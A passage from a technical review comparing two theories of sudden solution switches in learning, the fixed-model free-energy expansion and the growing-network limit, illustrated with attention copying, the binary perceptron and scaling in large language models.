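The switch is gradual in a finite network, where χL is finite, and becomes a jump as χL tends to infinity. The log-odds between the minima are χL times their difference in A, plus smaller terms. With χ = 30 and L = 25, the log-odds change by about 5 per additional sequence, so the copying solution's share rises from 10% to 90% over about one sequence. If χL were ten times smaller, the same rise would take about nine sequences. This calculation leaves out variation between datasets, because the theory replaces the finite sample with its population average.

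The change is more gradual in "linear" attention, which omits softmax. Uniform attention strengthens continuously from zero, starting at about 23 sequences according to the formula, though Lavie and colleagues put the transition near 100 when they describe the experiments. Copying then gradually takes over, at around 322 sequences according to the formula. Some Adam runs got stuck in worse minima, and the reported Adam results exclude them. With softmax, every run reached the best minimum.

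### Comparing the two approaches

| | Fixed model | Growing network |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The model, prior and data source | A ratio such as n/N or n/d² |
| Cost of the better solution | Δλ·log n + Δc | Lost entropy, of the same order as the fit |
| Sharpness | Often gradual | Sharper as the network grows |
| What one has to know | Loss, λ and constant of each phase | The data distribution, a suitable order parameter and the entropy at each value of it |
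| Best suited to | Small models with known solutions | Large, regular networks with random inputs |

The binary perceptron shows why the switch can become sharper as a network grows. Near the threshold of 1.245N examples, where N is the number of weights, each example adds an average of about 0.39 to the log-odds of the teacher. In a typical dataset, the teacher's share of the posterior therefore rises from 10% to 90% over about 11 examples, whatever the value of N. The switching point also varies between datasets, by an amount that grows no faster than √N. When N is large enough, both the width of the switch and this variation are small compared with the threshold. In the polygon network, by contrast, the width of the switch from the pentagon to the hexagon is about 40% of its critical sample size.

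The growing-network approach does not require learning coefficients, but it usually requires much stronger assumptions about the data. Most of the examples above assume random inputs and a teacher with the same architecture as the student. Haussler and colleagues note that most of the work is finding the right scaling and a good bound on the entropy. The right scaling need not be n/N. In the copy-head theory, the switch occurs at about 300 sequences, although the attention matrix alone has 100 million parameters.

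Barbier and colleagues point out that developers of large language models typically increase parameters and training tokens in similar proportion, so in size these models are closer to the growing-network setting. But text is far from random, and nobody has a complete list of a large language model's solutions, so neither approach can yet predict a switch in such a model.

None of these papers derives a critical ratio from learning coefficients, or the switch equation from the growing-network limit. Both methods compare free energies, and in the continuous perceptron they agree once the constant term is included. A general derivation would need to show how the constants and the remainder in Watanabe's expansion grow with the number of parameters, but his theorem bounds the remainder only for a fixed model. Researchers have connected different growing limits in the two-layer network, where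 the error predicted for very small n/d² matches the error that an earlier theory, for n proportional to d, predicts for very large n/d.
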